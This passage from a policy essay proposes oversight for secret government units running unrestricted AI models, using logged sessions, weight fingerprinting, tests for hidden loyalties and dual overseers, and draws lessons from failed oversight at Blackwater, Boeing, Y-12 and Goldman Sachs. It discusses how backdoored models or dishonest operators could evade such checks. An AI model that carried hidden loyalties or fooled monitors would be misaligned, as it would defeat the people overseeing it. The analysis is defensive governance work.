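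The hardest objection is political interference. A hostile Congress could use an overseer to search for embarrassing material before an election, or to obstruct a policy it had failed to vote down. Judges may also know little about intelligence work. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ordered the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to follow their own rules before dismissing 19 officers. According to Blaze News' *No slaughter for the CIA's DEI office* (2026), Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented, arguing that Congress had given the agencies' directors "unfettered discretion" over dismissals to keep courts out of them.

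A narrow remit would partly address this objection. The overseer could ask who had used the model, against whom and under what legal authority, but not whether the policy was wise. Reporting to senior legislators from both parties would make it harder for one party to exploit the findings. However, legislators from the president's party could then warn the White House about an inquiry, and there is no obvious way to prevent that.

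### Where the overseer could come from

The executive branch has at least some influence over every likely source of overseers in the United States.

| Source | Who clears the overseer | Who can dismiss the overseer | Whom the overseer may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | The executive controls entry to the most secret programmes | GAO; removing its head takes impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress | Members and committees of Congress with the right access |
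| A court | The executive vets the court's experts, though judges need no clearance | The judge | The court, which would normally keep the matter sealed |
| An inspector general's office | The executive | The office, for its staff; the president, for the inspector general | The head of the agency, and Congress |
| A second agency | The executive | The agency's head | The agency's head and the president |

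GAO is furthest from the president's control. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that the majority in *Slaughter* accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. But in 1986 the court ruled that Congress cannot give executive powers to GAO's head, because Congress can remove that person. A GAO overseer could therefore examine and report on a secret unit, but probably could not order it to stop.

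Legislators may also be told about a secret programme without being able to evaluate it. After a 2003 briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme because the rules prevented him from consulting staff or a lawyer. An overseer with technical training would have helped only if the rules had allowed Rockefeller to talk to them.

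As at Larkfield, the overseer's notes should stay off the unit's equipment, even though this makes a leak somewhat more likely. Senate staff investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners had to read the agency's files on CIA-supplied computers. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the staff's side of the network, although a review board appointed by the agency later recommended no punishment.

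Judges have the most secure jobs, but American courts usually wait for someone to bring a case. Britain combines judges with inspectors. Judicial commissioners must approve ministers' most intrusive surveillance warrants, and inspectors from the same office visit the intelligence agencies. The prime minister generally needs a vote of both houses of Parliament to remove a commissioner. The British system is probably the closest existing model for an overseer of secret AI work, although reviewing a warrant is easier than reviewing thousands of sessions.

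Inspectors general know their agencies well, but the defence secretary can cite national security to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an investigation. Congress must then be notified. A second agency could supply skilled people quickly and might expose a rogue unit, but it would offer little protection against a president who commands both.

### The January 2025 dismissals

The law gives inspectors general some protection by requiring a president to give both houses of Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days before removing one, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 of them without doing so. TribLive reports that they received identical two-sentence emails that mentioned "changing priorities". The dismissals affected all but two of the cabinet departments that had inspectors general.

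Eight of the fired watchdogs sued in February. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She found no irreparable harm because Trump could have given proper notice and dismissed them again 30 days later, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Slaughter*.

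René Rocque, an acting inspector general at the Education Department, had even less protection. Rocque told Congress that the department was obstructing an investigation into its staff cuts. Less than two weeks later, Trump removed Rocque, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The timing is suspicious but does not prove why Trump acted.

The law had never forbidden these dismissals, so they tested a duty to give notice rather than protection from dismissal. That duty did not deter a president who was willing to ignore it. The rules on replacements may matter more, because an acting inspector general must come from within an inspector general's office. Lawfare (2025) argued that this would make it hard but not impossible to install loyalists, and that the outcome would depend on whether Congress defended the inspectors general.

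Career employees have done somewhat better in court. A federal judge ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired the prosecutor Maurene Comey, and rejected the argument that Congress could not limit the removal of federal prosecutors. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that Comey won back pay. By the time of the ruling, though, she had already taken another job. In the CIA case, the officers won the right to appeal and seek reassignment, as Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* explains. But neither the officers nor the court claimed that the agencies had to keep them.

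A career employee is therefore probably a safer overseer than a presidential appointee. Even so, a court might take months to rule on a dismissal, and a secret unit could do a great deal in that time, so the oversight has to keep working after an overseer is dismissed.

### A minimum design

Suppose a secret unit of 25 people runs a model without safeguards on a closed network. Congress could pass a law making the unit's access to the model depend on having two overseers with different employers. GAO would employ one, who would report to the senior member of each party on the House and Senate intelligence committees. The other would be a career employee of an inspector general's office in a different department, who could pause a session. Each could speak to the other, to those four legislators and to a designated judge without asking permission.

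The unit's system would copy every request and answer to GAO's storage in real time. Each entry would include a code calculated from the previous entry, so a missing entry would be obvious. GAO would encrypt the logs and create three keys, one for each overseer and one for the judge. Any two keys would open the logs, so a single overseer could not leak the whole archive, and dismissing one would not lock the others out.

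GAO would also test the model's weights for hidden loyalties and record their digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The overseers would check each day that the running model still had the same fingerprint. They would need their own tool, because a dishonest unit could supply one that always showed a match.

Clearances need the most care, because a department could refuse them to block overseers it cannot dismiss. The government should clear a pool of perhaps 12 people before anyone knows which unit each will join, and the overseers' employers should choose from the pool by lot. The department could object to someone only in writing, and the judge would have five working days to rule. Until then the person would stay, unless the judge saw an immediate danger. If either post fell vacant, a deputy from the pool would take over the same day. Without a deputy,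 the unit would have to stop all but emergency work, which could last no more than seven days.

Congress would have to write this procedure into law explicitly. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a board hearing federal employees' appeals could not second-guess the Navy's decision to deny a security clearance, but its opinion left Congress some room to allow such review. A president would probably challenge the law and might win.

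Suppose someone in the unit asks the model one night to summarise the private messages of a senator's aide. A screening program flags the American name. The next morning the overseers ask for the warrant, and the unit's director cannot produce one. The inspector general's employee pauses the work, and both overseers tell the four legislators. If the president has that employee dismissed that afternoon, GAO's overseer and the judge can still open the logs, and the unit cannot resume the work until a deputy arrives.

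### What this cannot prevent

A president could set up a second unit and tell neither the overseers nor Congress. Developers could make this harder by reporting to GAO every copy of a model's weights that they deliver to the government. But officials could use a model whose weights anyone can download, or copy one they already have. Large purchases of computing equipment might reveal the second unit, if somebody outside the programme could see them.

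The design also depends on people obeying it. Guards could keep the overseers out of the building, and a judge's order would achieve nothing if officials ignored it. A coup that took one weekend might be over before the legislators met. If the president's allies controlled both houses of Congress, the four legislators might take no action even if they were told everything.

Overseers might miss a loyalty hidden in a model's weights, since the best tests still need the training data and can fail even with it. The government should therefore never give one model sole control of anything that could help someone seize power, even if the model has passed every test. A second model from another developer could check its work, although officials who wanted a loyal system might pressure both developers.

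## How on-site oversight has failed and the signs that showed it

This section draws on four American cases of failed oversight in older fields, all with detailed official records, because no AI overseer has been in post long enough for a failure to teach us much. The cases concern a security company in Iraq, an aircraft maker, a nuclear weapons plant and a central bank's team at Goldman Sachs. In each case, overseers worked on or close to the site, and somebody had written down a serious problem before the event that made the case famous.

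### Blackwater in Iraq

The State Department paid Blackwater to guard American diplomats in Baghdad and central Iraq. Blackwater's guards drove armed convoys through crowded streets, and the contract allowed them to use force only in defence. The department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security was supposed to supervise them from the embassy, but diplomats could hardly leave the compound without Blackwater.

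Warnings had accumulated for two years. According to *Additional Information about Blackwater USA* (2007), a memo by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, Blackwater's guards opened fire in 195 incidents between January 2005 and mid-September 2007. They fired first in 84 percent of these incidents, usually from a moving vehicle that did not stop to see whether anyone was hurt. In December 2006 a drunken Blackwater employee killed a guard of Iraq's vice president. The State Department let the company fly the employee out of Iraq within 36 hours, then agreed with Blackwater on a $15,000 payment. An official wrote that they wanted to help Blackwater resolve the matter "so we can continue with our protective mission".

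The committee's staff found no evidence that the department had tried to restrain Blackwater. But guards from another contractor, Triple Canopy, fired first in 30 of their 36 shootings up to April 2007, almost the same proportion as Blackwater's guards. That points to weak supervision of all the contractors, or to the danger of the job, as well as to one bad company.

In August 2007 two State Department investigators, Jean Richter and Donald Thomas, went to Iraq to look into Blackwater's conduct. The BBC's *A Blackwater official threatened to kill a government investigator* reports that they found understaffed missions, unauthorised weapons and heavy drinking. Richter said Blackwater's project manager told him on 21 August that he could kill him on the spot and nobody would do anything about it. The embassy ordered the investigators home, and its acting security chief wrote that they had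 become "unsustainably disruptive to day-to-day operations".

On 31 August Richter warned the department in a memo, quoted by Common Dreams (2014), that the structures for monitoring its contracts had become "subservient to the contractors themselves". *Blackwater and the “Subservient” State Department*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), adds that Richter's superiors took no action against the company. On 16 September Blackwater guards opened fire in Baghdad's Nisour Square and killed 17 Iraqi civilians.

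Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice then ordered government agents to ride with Blackwater's convoys and had cameras installed in the vehicles, as The Washington Times (2007) reported. The department also set up a team to investigate every shot. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Status of the Secretary of State’s Panel on Personal Protective Services* (2008) reports that the number of times the department's security contractors used deadly force fell from 89 in 2007 to one in the first ten months of 2008.

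Embassy officials mainly credited the decline to improved security in Iraq. The timing partly supports them, since the count had already fallen to four or five a month in late 2007, before the department had fitted most of the cameras. But the count stayed near zero when heavy fighting returned to Baghdad in the spring of 2008, so the agents, cameras and stricter firearms rules probably helped too. The embassy's definition of deadly force also makes the decline look larger than it was. The new team investigated 13 firearms discharges in 2008, though some involved contractors who worked less directly for the embassy.

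The cameras were a good investment. The inspector general considered them a cheaper substitute for putting an agent in every convoy. The recordings also helped to check Iraqi complaints about traffic accidents by showing that some of the accused vehicles had been elsewhere.

The agents in the convoys learned a lot about the driving but little about the contract. They worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and protecting diplomats came first. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of Diplomatic Security’s Management of Personal Protective Services in Iraq* (2009) found that six Blackwater employees worked in the office that tracked government equipment, and that Blackwater staff had inspected their own company. No contracting officer, the official with the power to enforce the contract, had visited Iraq since March 2006. Agents served 12-month tours that included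 nearly two months of leave, and most of them changed over in the same summer. The department's internal reviewers admitted toning down their written reports to avoid embarrassing the bureau.

Another audit suggests that direct checking by government staff can work. For the *Joint Audit of Blackwater Contract and Task Orders* (2009), the State Department Office of Inspector General and the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), a temporary watchdog, looked for a random sample of more than 500 items of property. They found every weapon and vehicle, which government staff had been counting themselves. They could not find 9 percent of the other items, such as radios and body armour, which got much less attention, though the department later said it had located all but two vests. People also keep a closer eye on rifles than on binoculars, so the government's counting may not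 be the only reason for the difference. The auditors also estimated that the department could have deducted about $55 million from Blackwater's bills for understaffing in 2006 and 2007, but it had deducted nothing.

Later audits suggest, but do not prove, that the improvement lasted for a while. In *Rebuilding Iraq* (2008), GAO found that oversight of security contractors had improved but doubted that the Defense Department could keep up the number of overseers. SIGIR's *Investigation and Remediation Records Concerning Incidents of Weapons Discharges* (2009) found that records of shootings by the department's contractors were incomplete. In SIGIR's *Monitoring Responsibilities for Serious Incidents Involving Private Security Contractors* (2011), traffic accidents and trouble at checkpoints made up 57 percent of reported incidents. But Diplomatic Security had not answered the auditors' requests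 for information, and nobody had decided who would monitor many of the contractors after American troops left.

Even after the killings, the department renewed Blackwater's contract in 2008, according to POGO. A jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

Unlike the embassy, Larkfield's developer can suspend Larkfield without endangering its own staff. A developer is in a weaker position if it cannot release a model until a firm like Irregular has tested it. Such a developer should have a second testing firm ready, or it may also come to see an inspector as a disruption.

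### Boeing's power to certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers do part of its work. Boeing employees in a special unit checked much of each new design on the FAA's behalf and signed the certificate stating that each finished aircraft was safe to fly. Boeing selected and paid them. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

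Problems appeared early on both sides of this arrangement. In 2012 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA managers had not always supported employees who tried to hold Boeing to account. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees who represented the FAA said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

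Boeing developed the 737 MAX with new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay Boeing judged could be catastrophic. A House committee found in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about this result and none had told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change.

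MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing certificates for finished MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who represented the agency and banned Boeing from interfering with them. In 2024, an expert panel reported that managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against these employees but could still affect their pay.

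In January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the plug during a repair without recording it, then put it back without its four bolts. By then the FAA had taken back the job of issuing every MAX certificate, which removed a conflict of interest, so a government inspector had presumably signed for this aircraft. But an interior panel covered the place where the bolts should have been, so the inspector could not have seen that they were missing.

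Accident investigators mainly blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, but also criticised the FAA's surveillance. The agency's head, Mike Whitaker, conceded that it had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork. The FAA sent more inspectors to the factories and, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*, capped production at 38 MAX jets a month. It allowed a higher rate in October 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that FAA inspectors kept working in Boeing's plants through that month's government shutdown.

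The FAA gradually gave Boeing back the power to sign certificates. FAA (2025) announced that Boeing and the agency would issue them in alternating weeks for some aircraft from 29 September. FAA (2026) reported that the two had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months, so Boeing could issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July. This freed government inspectors to look at earlier stages of assembly, where they might see parts such as bolts before panels cover them.

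Alternating weeks are a sensible test, because a lenient inspector should report fewer faults than a strict one on the same production line. But the FAA's announcement gives no counts, and Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the agency was comparing them. The test also cannot reveal faults that both sides miss. A developer that wanted to let Larkfield do some of its own checks could improve on the test by having the overseer repeat randomly chosen jobs without telling Larkfield which ones.

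Airways points out that the restored power does not include approving the design of either aircraft. When the agency approved the smaller MAX-7 in August, it stressed that it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other critical areas, where delegation had failed before the crashes (FAA, 2026).

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores much of America's highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon. In 2012 one contractor ran the plant and another, WSI, guarded it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, had an office on the site to oversee both.

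Before dawn on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences and reached the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and hammered at the wall. Guards inside heard the hammering but thought it was maintenance work. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months. The alarm system produced so many false alarms that guards had grown used to them.

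The Energy Department's inspector general found that federal officials at Y-12 had known about the broken equipment. But their agency's policy was to rely on the contractors' own systems for checking performance. One official understood that federal staff should look at whether the contractors achieved their mission and leave them to decide how. People in the weapons complex called this approach "eyes on, hands off". The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had also seen the symptoms and trusted the operator to deal with them, but at Y-12 this trust was official policy.

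There had been good reason to doubt the contractors' assurances. In 2004 the inspector general reported that Y-12 guards had seen details of simulated attacks before a test in 2003. The inspector general's office had also heard accounts of similar cheating going back to the 1980s. A few weeks after the break-in, an inspector found an upcoming written test, with the answers, in a guard's patrol car. High marks on such tests were weak evidence of how the guards would respond to a real intruder.

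WSI lost the contract, the government cut the operator's fee by about $12 million, and federal staff began to check security more directly. But the following June, a guard waved a woman who was looking for an apartment through a gate. GAO found in 2015 that the agency still lacked clear rules on when to rely on contractors' own assurance systems. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the plant became much safer, because the results of the most demanding tests are secret.

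No federal overseer had tested the fence without telling the guards, as the protesters did in two hours. Nobody had tested the internet connection at Irregular either.

### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's oversight of Goldman Sachs is the best-documented case of an overseer's own colleagues discouraging criticism, although banks hold a licence rather than delegated AI capabilities. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much.

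Beim's 2009 report, which includes the remark about capture setting in within three weeks, found that supervisors deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own managers. They also looked so hard for consensus that strong findings became weak. Beim recommended hiring people who would ask difficult questions and encouraging them to speak up.

The New York Fed hired a group of specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman in late 2011. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014.

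One set of recordings concerns a deal in which Goldman took a fee to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander look better capitalised. The senior Fed official on the team called the deal "legal but shady". The team planned to press Goldman on whether it should have sought the regulator's agreement, but raised the matter gently. Afterwards one member worried that pushing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superior pressed her to soften that conclusion, and the Fed dismissed her soon after she refused.

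The New York Fed said it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision, and that it based personnel decisions on job performance. Goldman said it did have a conflicts policy. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaking did not count as a law or regulation under the statute she sued under, so the ruling did not settle whether the supervisors were too lenient. The published extracts are a small part of the recordings, and colleagues can honestly disagree about whether a policy is adequate. Still, three years after Beim's report, the supervisors on the recordings behaved much as he had described.

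The hiring therefore seems to have addressed only part of the problem. The New York Fed had recruited someone who would ask difficult questions, but her managers could still dismiss her. The Federal Reserve's board in Washington had already been taking more control over supervision of the largest banks, and in late 2014 it began reviewing whether dissenting views reached senior officials. GAO reported in 2017 that the Federal Reserve had policies to protect examiners' independence but needed to carry some of them out better.

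### Signs of capture and how to check them

Each case showed a sign that an outsider could have counted at the time. The table lists six such signs. Each can have an innocent cause, so none proves that the overseer was captured. An inspectorate therefore needs a check whose result depends on whether the overseer has been captured.

| Sign | An innocent explanation | A check that tells the two apart |
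|---|---|---|
| Findings become milder between draft and final report | New evidence, or a correction of fact | Someone from another inspectorate compares the drafts with the evidence and looks for changes that nothing in the file supports |
| No unannounced visits or tests | Too few staff, or a real safety problem | Send a visitor from elsewhere without telling the overseer, and compare the results with those of announced visits |
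| Information arrives only through the leader | In a small firm, the leader may know most | Get the same facts from a client, the developer or an engineer, and see whether they match |
| Overseers leave to work for the host | Few other employers need their skills | Repeat a sample of their last year's checks, and compare their errors with those of colleagues who went elsewhere |
| Staff stop talking to the overseer | Nothing is wrong, or the overseer is new | Have an outsider interview the same staff in private, and see whether they raise problems they had kept from the overseer |
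| The delegating body never uses its penalties | The contractor has kept to the contract | List the breaches shown in the records and ask for a written reason why each went unpunished |

Inspectorates can measure how much findings are softened only if they keep every draft. They could rate each finding's seriousness from 1 to 5 when the overseer first writes it and again in the final report, and note any evidence that arrived in between. They should also record what overseers say in briefings. The State Department's reviewers in Iraq were franker aloud than on paper, so comparing written drafts alone might have missed the softening.

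The number of surprise visits can mislead if someone warns the contractor. The guards at Y-12 took supposedly demanding tests that measured little. Larkfield's inspectorate could look for unusual activity just before a visit, such as a burst of deleted files or a sudden fall in the number of sessions. If this happens before visits that only the inspectorate knew about, someone in the inspectorate may be leaking the dates.

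The inspectorate can check how much an overseer depends on the founder by tracing 20 factual statements from the overseer's recent reports to their sources. Suppose 16 came from the founder and were not checked elsewhere. The overseer may just be busy or new, so a second inspector can check all 16 against records held by the developer and the clients. If they are accurate, the overseer needs to work more independently but probably has not hidden anything. If several are false in ways that favour Larkfield, the inspectorate should open an investigation.

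Overseers' moves to jobs with a host need similar care. By 2007 Blackwater's vice chairman was a former State Department counterterrorism official, and its parent company employed the Pentagon's former inspector general. The House committee's memo does not show that either had done Blackwater a favour in office. But overseers can also help a host after they leave. In 2014 a former New York Fed employee working at Goldman obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague still at the Fed. An inspectorate should therefore cut off departing overseers' access on their last day and tell their old colleagues not to discuss cases with them.

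A lack of complaints is hardest to interpret at a contractor as small as Larkfield. If staff raised ten concerns with the overseer last year and one this year, the founder may have fixed the problems or frightened people out of reporting them. Boeing's survey is a useful model because its questions directly addressed pressure on employees and their fear of reporting it. The visiting inspectorate could ask the same two questions at Larkfield every year. Because Larkfield has only 40 staff, the inspectorate should publish only the totals, without job titles, so that the founder can't work out who complained.

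The inspectorate should also record complaints from the host. The embassy sent Richter home for disrupting operations. Such a complaint may be fair, since an overseer can be rude or careless, so the inspectorate should check whether it came just after an awkward finding and have someone else finish the inspection before deciding whether to replace the overseer. If the second inspector confirms the finding, the complaint was probably a response to it.

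Small samples will produce false alarms. Suppose each of an honest overseer's findings has a 10 percent chance of being softened without a recorded reason, and the inspectorate examines ten findings from each overseer every quarter. About 7 percent of honest overseers would have three or more softened findings by chance. With four honest overseers, the chance of at least one false alarm in any quarter would be about 25 percent. The inspectorate should therefore respond to three softened findings with a check, and wait for the result before accusing anyone.

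Comparing overseers helps set such thresholds, but it cannot reveal leniency that the whole inspectorate shares. An outside reviewer should therefore occasionally rate a sample without knowing which inspectorate it came from.

### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

These four cases are well known because something went badly wrong. Congress and inspectors general wrote little about contractors whose overseers did a good job, and even less about captured overseers whose contractors never had a public disaster. The cases therefore cannot show, even roughly, how often on-site oversight fails.

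The same gap limits what an inspectorate can conclude from the signs. Suppose 10 of 100 overseers are captured, and findings become milder without good reason at 8 of those 10 placements and at 27 of the other 90. The sign would then appear at 35 placements, and the chance that the overseer at any one of them was captured would be 8 in 35, or 23 percent. If the sign appeared at only 9 of the other 90, the chance would be 8 in 17, or 47 percent. Studying failures can help to estimate how often the sign appears when an overseer is captured, but not how often it appears when an overseer is honest.

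Hindsight adds to the problem, because anyone who reads a file after a disaster knows which memo to look for. The State Department must have received many angry memos from Iraq that were not followed by a massacre.

Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing cases for other reasons. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American systems for enforcing security standards, chosen from varied industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that such systems work less well when their leadership and resources, requirements, checks or enforcement are weak. That fits the Blackwater contract, where the department could penalize understaffing but did not. But seven cases are also too few to give a failure rate.

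To estimate one, inspectorates would have to list every placement at the start and follow all of them, including the uneventful ones. They could record the six signs each quarter and have outsiders investigate a random sample of placements, whether or not any sign had appeared. Getting useful numbers would still take years. If thorough investigations of 20 completed placements found no captured overseer, the true rate of capture could be as high as about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 100 placements and no captures, the upper limit would fall to about 3 percent.
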